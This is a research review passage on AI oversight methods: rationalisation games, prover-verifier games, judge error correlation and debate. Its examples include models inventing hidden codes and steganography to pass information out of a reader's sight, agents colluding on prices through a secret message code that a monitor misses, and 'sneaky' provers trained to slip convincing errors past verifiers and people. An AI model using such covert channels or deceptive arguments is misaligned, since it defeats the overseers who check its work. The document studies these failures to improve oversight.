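In selective rationalisation, two networks cooperate to classify a text and show which words determined the classification. The generator picks a few words from a text, such as a beer review. The predictor sees only those words and predicts whether the review is positive. Training rewards both networks when the prediction is right, in the hope that the selected words will be the reason for the prediction.

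Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, pointed out that a generator and predictor can label reviews correctly without giving any reason for the labels. Suppose half of 100 reviews are positive, and every review contains at least one comma and one full stop. The generator reads the whole review, so it can learn to recognise the positive ones by itself. It then passes the predictor a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. The predictor learns this code and labels all 100 correctly. But the only explanation for a negative label is a comma, even when the review says the beer "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water".

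The researchers found signs of something similar in practice. When they forced an existing system to select very few words, it tended to choose colours, such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". They suspect that it was using some colours to signal good reviews and others bad ones. The code didn't work well on new reviews, where accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text.

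Their remedy was to add an opponent, a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left behind. If L_p is the predictor's error and L_c the opponent's, the generator pays a penalty of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

The penalty disappears only when the opponent's error exceeds the predictor's by at least the margin h. Selecting only a comma now fails because "gross" and "swamp water" remain in the opponent's input. The generator has to select those words to remove them.

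The table shows results on beer reviews when the generator could select 10% of the words. A "label-aware" generator first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to select words, which makes it easier to send a code. The last column gives the share of selected words that fell in passages people had marked as relevant.

| Training | Accuracy | Relevant words |
|---|---|---|
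| Cooperative | 82.05% | 86.14% |
| Cooperative, with opponent | 83.45% | 86.54% |
| Label-aware | 87.10% | 68.37% |
| Label-aware, with opponent | 86.16% | 85.67% |

A model reading the full text reached 87.59% accuracy. The label-aware generator without an opponent almost matched it but chose much worse words, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have picked the system with the worst explanations. Adding the opponent lowered the generator's accuracy by about one point and restored nearly all of the lost explanation quality.

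The method worked less well on a question-matching task, where the leftover words remained almost as useful as the selected ones. Another weakness is that the opponent checks only that nothing useful is left out, not that the predictor uses the selected words for their meaning. A generator could therefore select all the right words and add a comma that signals the answer to the predictor.

Such codes can start by accident. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the cooperative game can create false links between words and labels even in clean data. Commas may be equally common in good and bad reviews, but if the generator happens to select them more often from bad ones, a comma predicts a bad review among the selected snippets, and the predictor learns to rely on it. Liu and colleagues used an attacker to look for these links and trained the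 predictor not to learn them.

CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image, developed a private code even though its training included adversaries from the start. One network, F, turns an aerial photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards them for making G(F(x)) match x, while two adversaries, called discriminators, check that the maps and photographs look real. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the rebuilt photographs showed details that weren't visible in the maps. For example, G perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed the roof as solid grey.

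F had hidden the missing detail in a faint, fine-grained pattern in the map. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did JPEG compression. G also became more sensitive to such patterns as training went on, which Chu and colleagues describe as cooperation. They attribute the behaviour to the task, because many different photographs fit the same map and so no ordinary map could have earned the full reward. When a shared reward requires more information than the readable channel can carry, it encourages the models to hide the rest.

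A recent method for explaining language models has the same structure. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained one model to describe another model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a text) and a partner model to rebuild those activations from the description. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers can't check a description directly and instead judge it by how well the partner rebuilds the activation.

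A description can evidently serve the partner model almost as well as an ordinary one while misleading a human reader. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers started the describing model off with implausible claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of claiming that a baking recipe is about dogs. After training, the partner could still account for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the ordinary version.

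### Giving the message to a second reader

One way to detect a private code is to give a message to a reader who wasn't there when the partners developed the code. Researchers can easily run a version of this test in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Agents that train together often invent conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) paired agents from separate training runs of the same method. They reasoned that agents that can't cooperate with partners from other runs are unlikely to cooperate with people.

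Agents can score much lower with unfamiliar partners than with their own, even when their training method was meant to discourage arbitrary conventions. In three-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with Hu and colleagues' method averaged 23.98 with their own partners and 17.36 with agents from other training runs.

For the beer reviews, the second reader should be a person or a classifier trained on ordinary reviews, because either would have to guess if given only a comma. A second reader trained on the generator's selections and the correct labels would learn the comma code too.

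*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) turned the idea into a test for conversations between AI agents. In a simulated market, colluding sellers used a secret code: a message starting with S meant "hold your price", and one starting with L meant "lower it". Denamganaï replayed the recorded conversations with the messages reworded but their meaning kept, and measured how much the partner's pricing decisions changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Denamganaï then subtracted the same measurement for an outsider, a fresh copy of the model without the secret instruction. The difference was 0.59 in markets with the code and between −0.10 and −0.01 in the three kinds of market without one. A monitor that read only the sender's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets.

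This was a fairly easy case, since Denamganaï supplied the code, scripted the messages and assumed that the colluders wouldn't adapt to the test. The test misses codes that depend on what a message means. If mentioning the weather meant "hold your price", rewording the remark would leave the signal intact. The test could also miss a convention stored in the partner's weights, because an outsider with the same weights might understand it.

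### When model and overseer make the same mistakes

An overseer's agreement with a model is reassuring only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each answers 90% of questions correctly, and the overseer objects whenever its own answer differs from the model's. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If they always give the same wrong answers to the same questions, both are wrong on 10%, and the overseer never catches a mistake. This can happen even if both are honest and exchange no secret signals.

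A common way to measure the overlap is to compare how often two models are both right or both wrong, c_obs, with how often this would happen by chance, c_exp:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two models with 90% accuracy, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. k is 0 when the models' mistakes are independent and 1 when they are identical. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined the measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account.

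Goel and colleagues then asked nine judge models to mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. The researchers note that these are correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias, they would need a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

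*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. Using an overseer from a different developer therefore helps less than one would hope.

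Newer studies mostly agree. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models checking answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when its origin was hidden. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

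However, some evidence suggests that different models make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of research and coding work, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% and 20.6% on average. These figures may still be above chance. If two checkers each made independent mistakes on 15% of items, both would be wrong on only about 8% of the items that at least one got wrong. The tasks were also more open-ended than multiple-choice tests, which may well make checkers' weaknesses more varied.

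In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and stronger correlations among the most accurate ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the researchers ignored the shared errors. They recommend that developers test their judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share, before relying on their agreement about anything new.

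## Can a model be trained to give answers that are easier to check?

The beer-review generator chose better words once it had an opponent as well as a partner. A prover-verifier game builds that opposition into the model's own reward. Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced these games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, borrowing the idea of an interactive proof from complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that the answer to a question is yes, and the verifier can use the prover's messages only as far as it can check them itself.

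In one of their experiments, the question was whether a grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. The prover saw the whole grid. The verifier could process only part of it, so it needed advice on where to look. Both were neural networks, and training reduced these two losses:

L_verifier = E[−log p(correct answer)]

L_prover = E[−log p(yes)]

Here p is the probability the verifier gives to an answer after receiving the prover's message. The verifier is rewarded for being right, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier favors yes. The verifier is therefore the prover's partner when the grid contains a blue plus and its opponent otherwise.

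### Why the verifier should move first

With exactly these rewards, the game can produce either reliable proofs or useless noise, depending on which network commits to its strategy first.

Suppose half the grids contain a blue plus and the prover must commit to a strategy first. If its messages are informative, the verifier will learn to read them, and might put the chance of a plus at 99% when there is one and 1% when there isn't. The prover's average loss is then about 2.31, nearly all of it from the grids without a plus. If the prover instead sends the same noise for every grid, the verifier can do no better than put the chance at 50%, and the prover's loss is only 0.69, so its best strategy is to reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

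If the verifier commits first, it can adopt the rule of looking where the prover points and answering yes only if there is a blue plus there. The prover can't change the rule, so it does best by pointing to a plus whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols, as long as the verifier commits before it sees the problem. A verifier that had already seen the grid could commit to "always yes" and be right without checking anything. Game theorists call this kind of equilibrium a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses a strategy assuming that the follower will make its best reply.

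When both players move at once, a good protocol is still an equilibrium. But a stalemate in which the verifier ignores the prover is also an equilibrium, because neither player can end it by changing only its own strategy.

Finding a true Stackelberg equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation and tested the verifier afterwards. For the tests, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, and they also searched directly for messages that would make it answer yes. The verifier still recognised every plus and rejected at least 99% of the grids without one. Another verifier, trained with a fully cooperative prover, also recognised every plus, but under attack it accepted every grid without one. The paper's tables label these rejection rates "precision", but the second verifier's rate is zero, and precision can't be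 zero for a verifier that accepts every true case. The captions also use "specificity", the share of false cases rejected, which fits the numbers.

The test was necessary because the verifier might have reached high accuracy during training by learning to spot an accidental feature of the prover's messages that correlated with the right answer.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

In Kirchner and colleagues' version for school mathematics, one large model serves as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, with a different prompt for each role. Training proceeds in rounds.

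Each round begins with a fresh copy of the small model, the verifier. It learns from solutions to half of the training problems, written by the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The verifier gives each solution z to a problem x a score V(x, z), which can be any number, and training minimises

−log σ(V(x, z_right) − V(x, z_wrong)) + λV(x, z)²

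The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the first term is small when the right solution far outscores the wrong one. The second term, weighted by a constant λ, keeps the scores centred on zero.

Next, a fresh copy of the large model trains on the other half of the problems. It receives the helpful or the sneaky role at random and writes a batch of solutions to the same problem. If V′ is a solution's score minus the average score of its batch, the rewards are:

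| Solution | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with an above-average score | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | −V′ | V′ |
| Right or wrong, with any other score | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover that gives 8 dollars as the price of the twelve pencils and scores 0.8 above average gets a reward of 0.8. A sneaky prover gets the same reward for an equally convincing wrong answer of 24 dollars. Only the new solutions carry over to the next round, where they join the next verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round is much less likely to work in the next.

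The last row of the table has the odd consequence that a helpful prover loses 1 for a correct solution with a below-average score, but only 0.5 for a wrong one that beats the average by 0.5. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a more natural reward, which gives the score V when the solution suits the role and −2 when it doesn't, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell right solutions from wrong ones by style without learning to check the mathematics. In support of this, a very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training with the natural reward. With the reward in the table, it could do so in early rounds but was close to guessing by the last round.

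The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. An early solution added 45 and 90 and got 110. A later one calculated how many gallons of paint two flatmates needed to cover 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. Its only error was to give 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the answer from three gallons to four.

The verifier improved too. Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifier from each round with new provers trained only in the sneaky role. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack on any version after the initial one succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained exploitable until the fourth round. The researchers acknowledge that these attacks are a small sample of what a determined opponent could try.

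### How far the equilibrium theorem reaches

The two conditions that the training aims at can be written formally. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's verdict on a solution, between 0 and 1. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it isn't, and let h be the helpful prover. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the conditions are:

- **Completeness:** for every problem x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
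- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ of the same class as h and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

They proved that a verifier and a helpful prover meet both conditions if and only if the pair is part of an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier moves first. They assumed that a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more reward than one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, those the verifier scores higher earn more.

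If the conditions hold, no player can gain by changing strategy. The verifier makes no errors, so it can't improve. The helpful prover already gets the highest possible reward, because its solution is right and receives a verdict of 1. The sneaky prover can't do better by choosing a different mistake, because every wrong solution receives a verdict of 0, and it would get an even lower reward for a right answer.

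Now suppose instead that the players are in equilibrium. The verifier must have zero error, because otherwise it could improve by judging every solution correctly, which gives zero error whatever the provers do. It must also give every wrong solution a verdict of 0. If it didn't, the sneaky prover would switch to a wrong solution with a higher verdict and cause an error. The helpful prover must give a right answer, because it would gain by switching from a wrong one, and the verifier must give that answer a verdict of 1, because anything lower would count as an error.

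The theorem assumes that provers can produce any solution, always give the same solution to the same problem, and always find their best reply. Real language models do none of these things reliably. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) found a similar weakness in the earlier result by Anil and colleagues. If the restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed, an equilibrium, even when one exists, is no longer necessary or sufficient for a valid proof system. The paper recovered the equivalence by allowing several messages in each direction and judging the players on their worst case instead of their average.

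They also tried the longer exchanges in practice. GPT-4o, as the prover, discussed Python programs with the weaker GPT-4o mini, which had to decide whether each program met its specification. Some programs contained a subtle bug. The best protocols raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. However, the lone verifier had learned to reject too many programs, partly because of how it was trained. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the true labels during training, its accuracy rose a lot, while accuracy with the exchanges improved little on average. Conversation therefore probably helps by less than 11%.

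The proof doesn't guarantee readable answers. It relies on a verifier that judges every solution correctly, and a verifier can do that by checking only the final answer. It could calculate that twelve pencils cost 8 dollars and accept any text that ends in 8, including gibberish, and it would still be complete and sound.

Kirchner and colleagues' baseline comes close to this case. They trained a prover against a program that compared the prover's final answer with the answer key. The program was in effect a perfect verifier that ignored the working. The prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, each solving the problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

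Only a verifier too weak to find the answer alone can create pressure for readable working. Hammond and Adam-Day make this part of their definition of the game, and Kirchner and colleagues' experiments with different sizes of verifier suggest the same. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. One with a ten-thousandth of the compute was too weak to check anything, and the prover filled its solutions with repetitive talk of "useful notations". The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

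Even with a verifier of a suitable size, the theorem gives no reason to expect that answers that a small language model can check easily will also be easy for a person to check, so this has to be tested experimentally.

### What people could check

In the main study, 75 people judged solutions to school mathematics problems. They had 45 seconds for each, without a calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model, the helpful prover at the end of each round, and two stages of the correctness-only baseline. Each person saw a balance of right and wrong solutions from each source and received no feedback. Kirchner and colleagues dropped four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

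Training for correctness alone made the solutions much harder to judge. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The effect was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most. Length may explain some of the effect, since a solution that works through a problem several times is hard to read in 45 seconds.

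Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. Kirchner and colleagues chart these results without stating percentages. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were right. This is a good result, but more modest than "improved legibility" might suggest. The starting model had learned from human-written derivations, and prover-verifier training preserved a readability that training for correctness alone had destroyed.

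The wrong solutions in this study were also the helpful prover's mistakes, not attempts to mislead. Only an earlier pilot tested people on sneaky solutions. Ten people had a minute for each one, and they labelled a fairly high share correctly, though their accuracy fell in later rounds. The paper's abstract presents that fall as a main finding. But the ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Learning would tend to hide a real decline, while fatigue could produce a false one, so the pilot is weak evidence either way.

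The same pilot also tested the arrangement developers use most often, which has no roles and uses the verifier's score as the whole reward. Several rounds of this training made the verifier somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. This is consistent with the view that the two roles matter for legibility, but the pilot can't settle the question because it had only ten judges, whose accuracy may have been affected by fatigue or practice.

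If the sneaky solutions really did become harder for people to catch, the training also made the model better at misleading people. Hammond and Adam-Day warn in their ethics statement that the game trains a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier, and that this skill could carry over to manipulating people. In Kirchner and colleagues' system, the helpful and sneaky provers share the same weights and differ only in their prompt, so anyone who released the helpful prover would also release the sneaky one. A developer could instead train two separate models and keep the sneaky one private, perhaps to generate flawed solutions for training critics, a use that Kirchner and colleagues suggest.

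### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee put their accuracy at 60% and 80%, respectively. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover kept half of the improvement from correctness-only training.

Some of the tax may come from details of the method. The helpful prover's accuracy tended to fall at the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with a sneaky prover that was learning to give wrong answers. The reward also penalized correct answers that the verifier scored as unconvincing. Another cause, according to Kirchner and colleagues, is that the prover had to use a single text both to work out the answer and to justify it, and a good way to find an answer may be a poor way to explain one. They suggest that having the model work out the answer first and write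 the justification afterwards might reduce or eliminate the tax.

A recent experiment found a similar loss of performance without any training. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) compared two ways of using a language model on 120 tasks: asking for the answer directly, and asking for a program that someone else can inspect and run to get the answer. With its largest budget, the direct method solved 93 tasks, compared with 68 for the programs. Giving the program methods more computation closed part of the gap. The direct method scored 63.8 with 1.39 calls to the model per task, and the program methods needed between about 5 and 10 calls to reach that level.

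Ordinary training may be unintentionally making some models less legible. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took correct chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models and gave two small models progressively longer openings of each chain. If a small model can finish the problem from a partial chain, the chain must have supplied steps that it could follow. Transfer utility is the small models' accuracy averaged over all the lengths.

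More accurate reasoning models tended to have lower transfer utility scores, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but came eleventh for transfer utility. The pattern has large exceptions, though. Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, so a capable model doesn't have to be hard to follow. However, it wrote long, repetitive chains of reasoning, which might suit a small model better than a busy person.

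Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to find mistakes in the larger models' reasoning. On competition mathematics, reasoning models with higher transfer utility were easier to check. Transfer utility correlated with the small models' precision, the share of their alarms that were justified, at 0.90 for mistakes that the researchers had planted and 0.87 for natural ones. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared or reversed once the researchers controlled for length. This is probably because a small model can redo a line of algebra but can't supply a fact about chemistry that it never learned, however clearly the argument is written.

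The usual training signals also don't reward this kind of clarity. Among correct solutions, the scores from three reward models (models that grade outputs during training) had almost no correlation with transfer utility. For all of these results, Roytburg and colleagues used small models as readers, not people.

Another drawback of prover-verifier training is that both the verifier and the provers need an answer key to learn from. Kirchner and colleagues had one for every problem, including about 100,000 problems that ChatGPT had helped generate. They hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers will stay legible on other problems, but they trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test this.

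For some tasks, a person can write the verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, in which a prover learns to convince a fixed verifier. The verifier has to be sound against every prover, so a badly trained model may fail to convince it but shouldn't be able to fool it. This is a much stronger safeguard than a learned verifier, but somebody has to know exactly what a valid proof looks like, which is rarely possible for an essay or a business plan.

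### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tried to remove the tax by giving the two jobs to different models. They train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's working in a form that a small verifier can check. In its helpful role, called "faithful", the translator has to give the same answer as the solver, whether or not that answer is right. In its sneaky role, it sees the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

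Their equilibrium theorem changes accordingly. When the verifier moves first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful to the solver and the verifier is complete and sound, whether or not the solver's answers are correct.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They trained for eight rounds and tested the system on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

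| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation could hardly reduce accuracy. In this sense the method avoids the tax by design. It matters more whether the translations are easier to check, which Kim and Lee didn't test on people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better organised over the rounds, and that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing mistakes in the second round than in the first.

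The 22.3% is a poor guide to how much the translator saves. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game differs from Kirchner and colleagues' in its models, training algorithm and prompts, and it gives the sneaky prover the true answer. It also stopped after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. Most importantly, the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, while the translator started from the solver's complete working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax they observed. An ordinary prover that could reason privately before writing would be a fairer comparison, and it might do nearly as well as the translator.

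When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the reward favors translations that hide the mistake well over those that make it easy to see. A faithful translation that scores above its batch average earns −V′, so the penalty grows as the mistake becomes more convincing, but a translation that scores below average earns a flat −2. Kim and Lee scale the scores so that their standard deviation is 1. In a batch of four, no score can then be more than about 1.7 above the average, so the penalty for an above-average score is always smaller than 2. The verifier still learns from these translations, with the correct labels, but the reward doesn't train the translator to help it.

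One of Kim and Lee's sample problems shows why a test on people is needed. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. In the eighth round, the faithful translation gives 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then gives the answer as 168 without a step that adds them. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the last step would accept the sneaky version and question the faithful one.

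## Does setting two models against each other help a judge?

A second model could have helped a reader of the sneaky library solution by pointing out that its total left out yesterday's books. Debate provides a rival model to point out such errors.

Some researchers use "debate" for a method without a judge. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) let copies of a model read each other's reasoning, then trained them to prefer the reasoning behind the majority's answer. This rewards the copies for agreeing, even when they share a mistake.

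### The game and its central claim

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which each debater states an answer and defends it in a limited number of short statements. A person then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks.

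A full answer would also compare the beaches and the weather in each season, but the debate follows a single line of argument. If both debaters choose their strongest reply at every turn, that line is evidence of how the whole argument would turn out. Similarly, a novice can guess which of two Go players is stronger by watching them finish one game. A debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has failed to defend its original answer.

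Unlike a sneaky prover, neither debater has to lie. Both may give the same answer, and Irving and colleagues hope training will lead both to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The rules require the judge to pick the model that exposes one misleading point by its opponent, even if the opponent made other points that the judge found moving. People may not find this natural. They are also prone to belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because they already agree with its conclusion.

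### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. The running time of such a program grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. They then compared which yes-or-no questions different arrangements could settle.

| Arrangement | The answer is yes if | Complexity class |
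|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One model offers evidence x | H(q, x) = 1 for some x | NP |
| A rival can reply with y | for some x, H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| The two alternate for many turns | the same pattern continues | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. Computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

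Counting prime numbers shows how little work the judge has to do. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose a debater claims 26. Its rival asks for separate counts for 1 to 50 and 51 to 100, and the debater has to lie about at least one of them, perhaps by giving 15 and 11. The rival knows the second count should be 10, so it asks the debater to split that range again. After about seven rounds, they disagree about a single number, such as 91. The judge only has to add up the counts and check that 91 is 7 times 13. Each extra round doubles the range a debate can cover.

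The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which would take an impossible amount of computing for many of these problems. It also assumes that the judge applies H without error or bias. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits and a small neural network as the judge. Given six random pixels from a picture, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in all. The honest player won on 88.9% of pictures, but the judge only had to choose between two digits instead of ten. When the judge chose among all ten and any mistake counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 74.4% of the time,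 which is a fairer comparison with 59.4%. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested the game but not whether models would learn good strategies through training.

The players could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. The economists Milgrom and Roberts had already studied this kind of contest in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), where rival parties try to influence a decision with information that the decision-maker can verify. Competition between the parties isn't generally enough to inform an unsophisticated decision-maker, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because whenever the known facts would lead to the wrong decision, one party gains by revealing another fact. This argument fails if the party that needs the missing fact can't find it, or if either party can invent one.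 Both can happen when language models debate.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater may know that its opponent's argument is wrong but be unable to say where the error is. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain it with a factoring example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

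A quick test can show that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can say that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but doesn't know which. If it challenges a range at random, it will probably pick one without a factor and lose the debate.

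In prover-estimator debate, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too low or too high. In simplified form, the prover's reward is

s × (t − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability, and t is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The prover sets s to 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" or 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the full protocol, the prover and estimator usually debate the chosen subclaim in the same way, and a person judges only the last subclaim.

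Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can give each "no factor here" claim a probability of 0.9. If the prover can't tell which claim is false and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

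However, some correct arguments earn the prover very little. If the number is prime, all ten claims are true, but the estimator can still give each a probability of 0.9 and conclude that the number has a factor. The prover can earn only 0.1 by pointing to any one of these errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε. For the ten ranges, ρ is 10, because ten subclaims that each change with probability 0.1 can change the conclusion every time. For a conclusion based on the majority of many studies, two-thirds of which support it, ρ is only 4.

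The main theorem covers completeness and soundness. An honest prover that can answer all its subclaims and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the depth of the debate. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the average reward close to 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the prover's chance of being right. Soundness doesn't require stability, so the protocol tends to reject unstable arguments, including valid ones. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, changes the definition of stability to correct an error in the original theorem.

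These guarantees may be hard to use. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 3, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256, although the last round alone can give a reward of up to 1. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so a developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

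Setting two models against each other didn't help the judge in the first attempt to train language models this way. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover barely changed from its starting point. The subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou describe a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training, but they say that this doesn't refute the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment was a poor test of the protocol, which depends on models breaking a question into sensible parts, because these models often couldn't do that.

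### Hidden stories and early results

Most experiments between 2022 and 2024 gave the debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this work, describes experiments with short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that only the debaters had read. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

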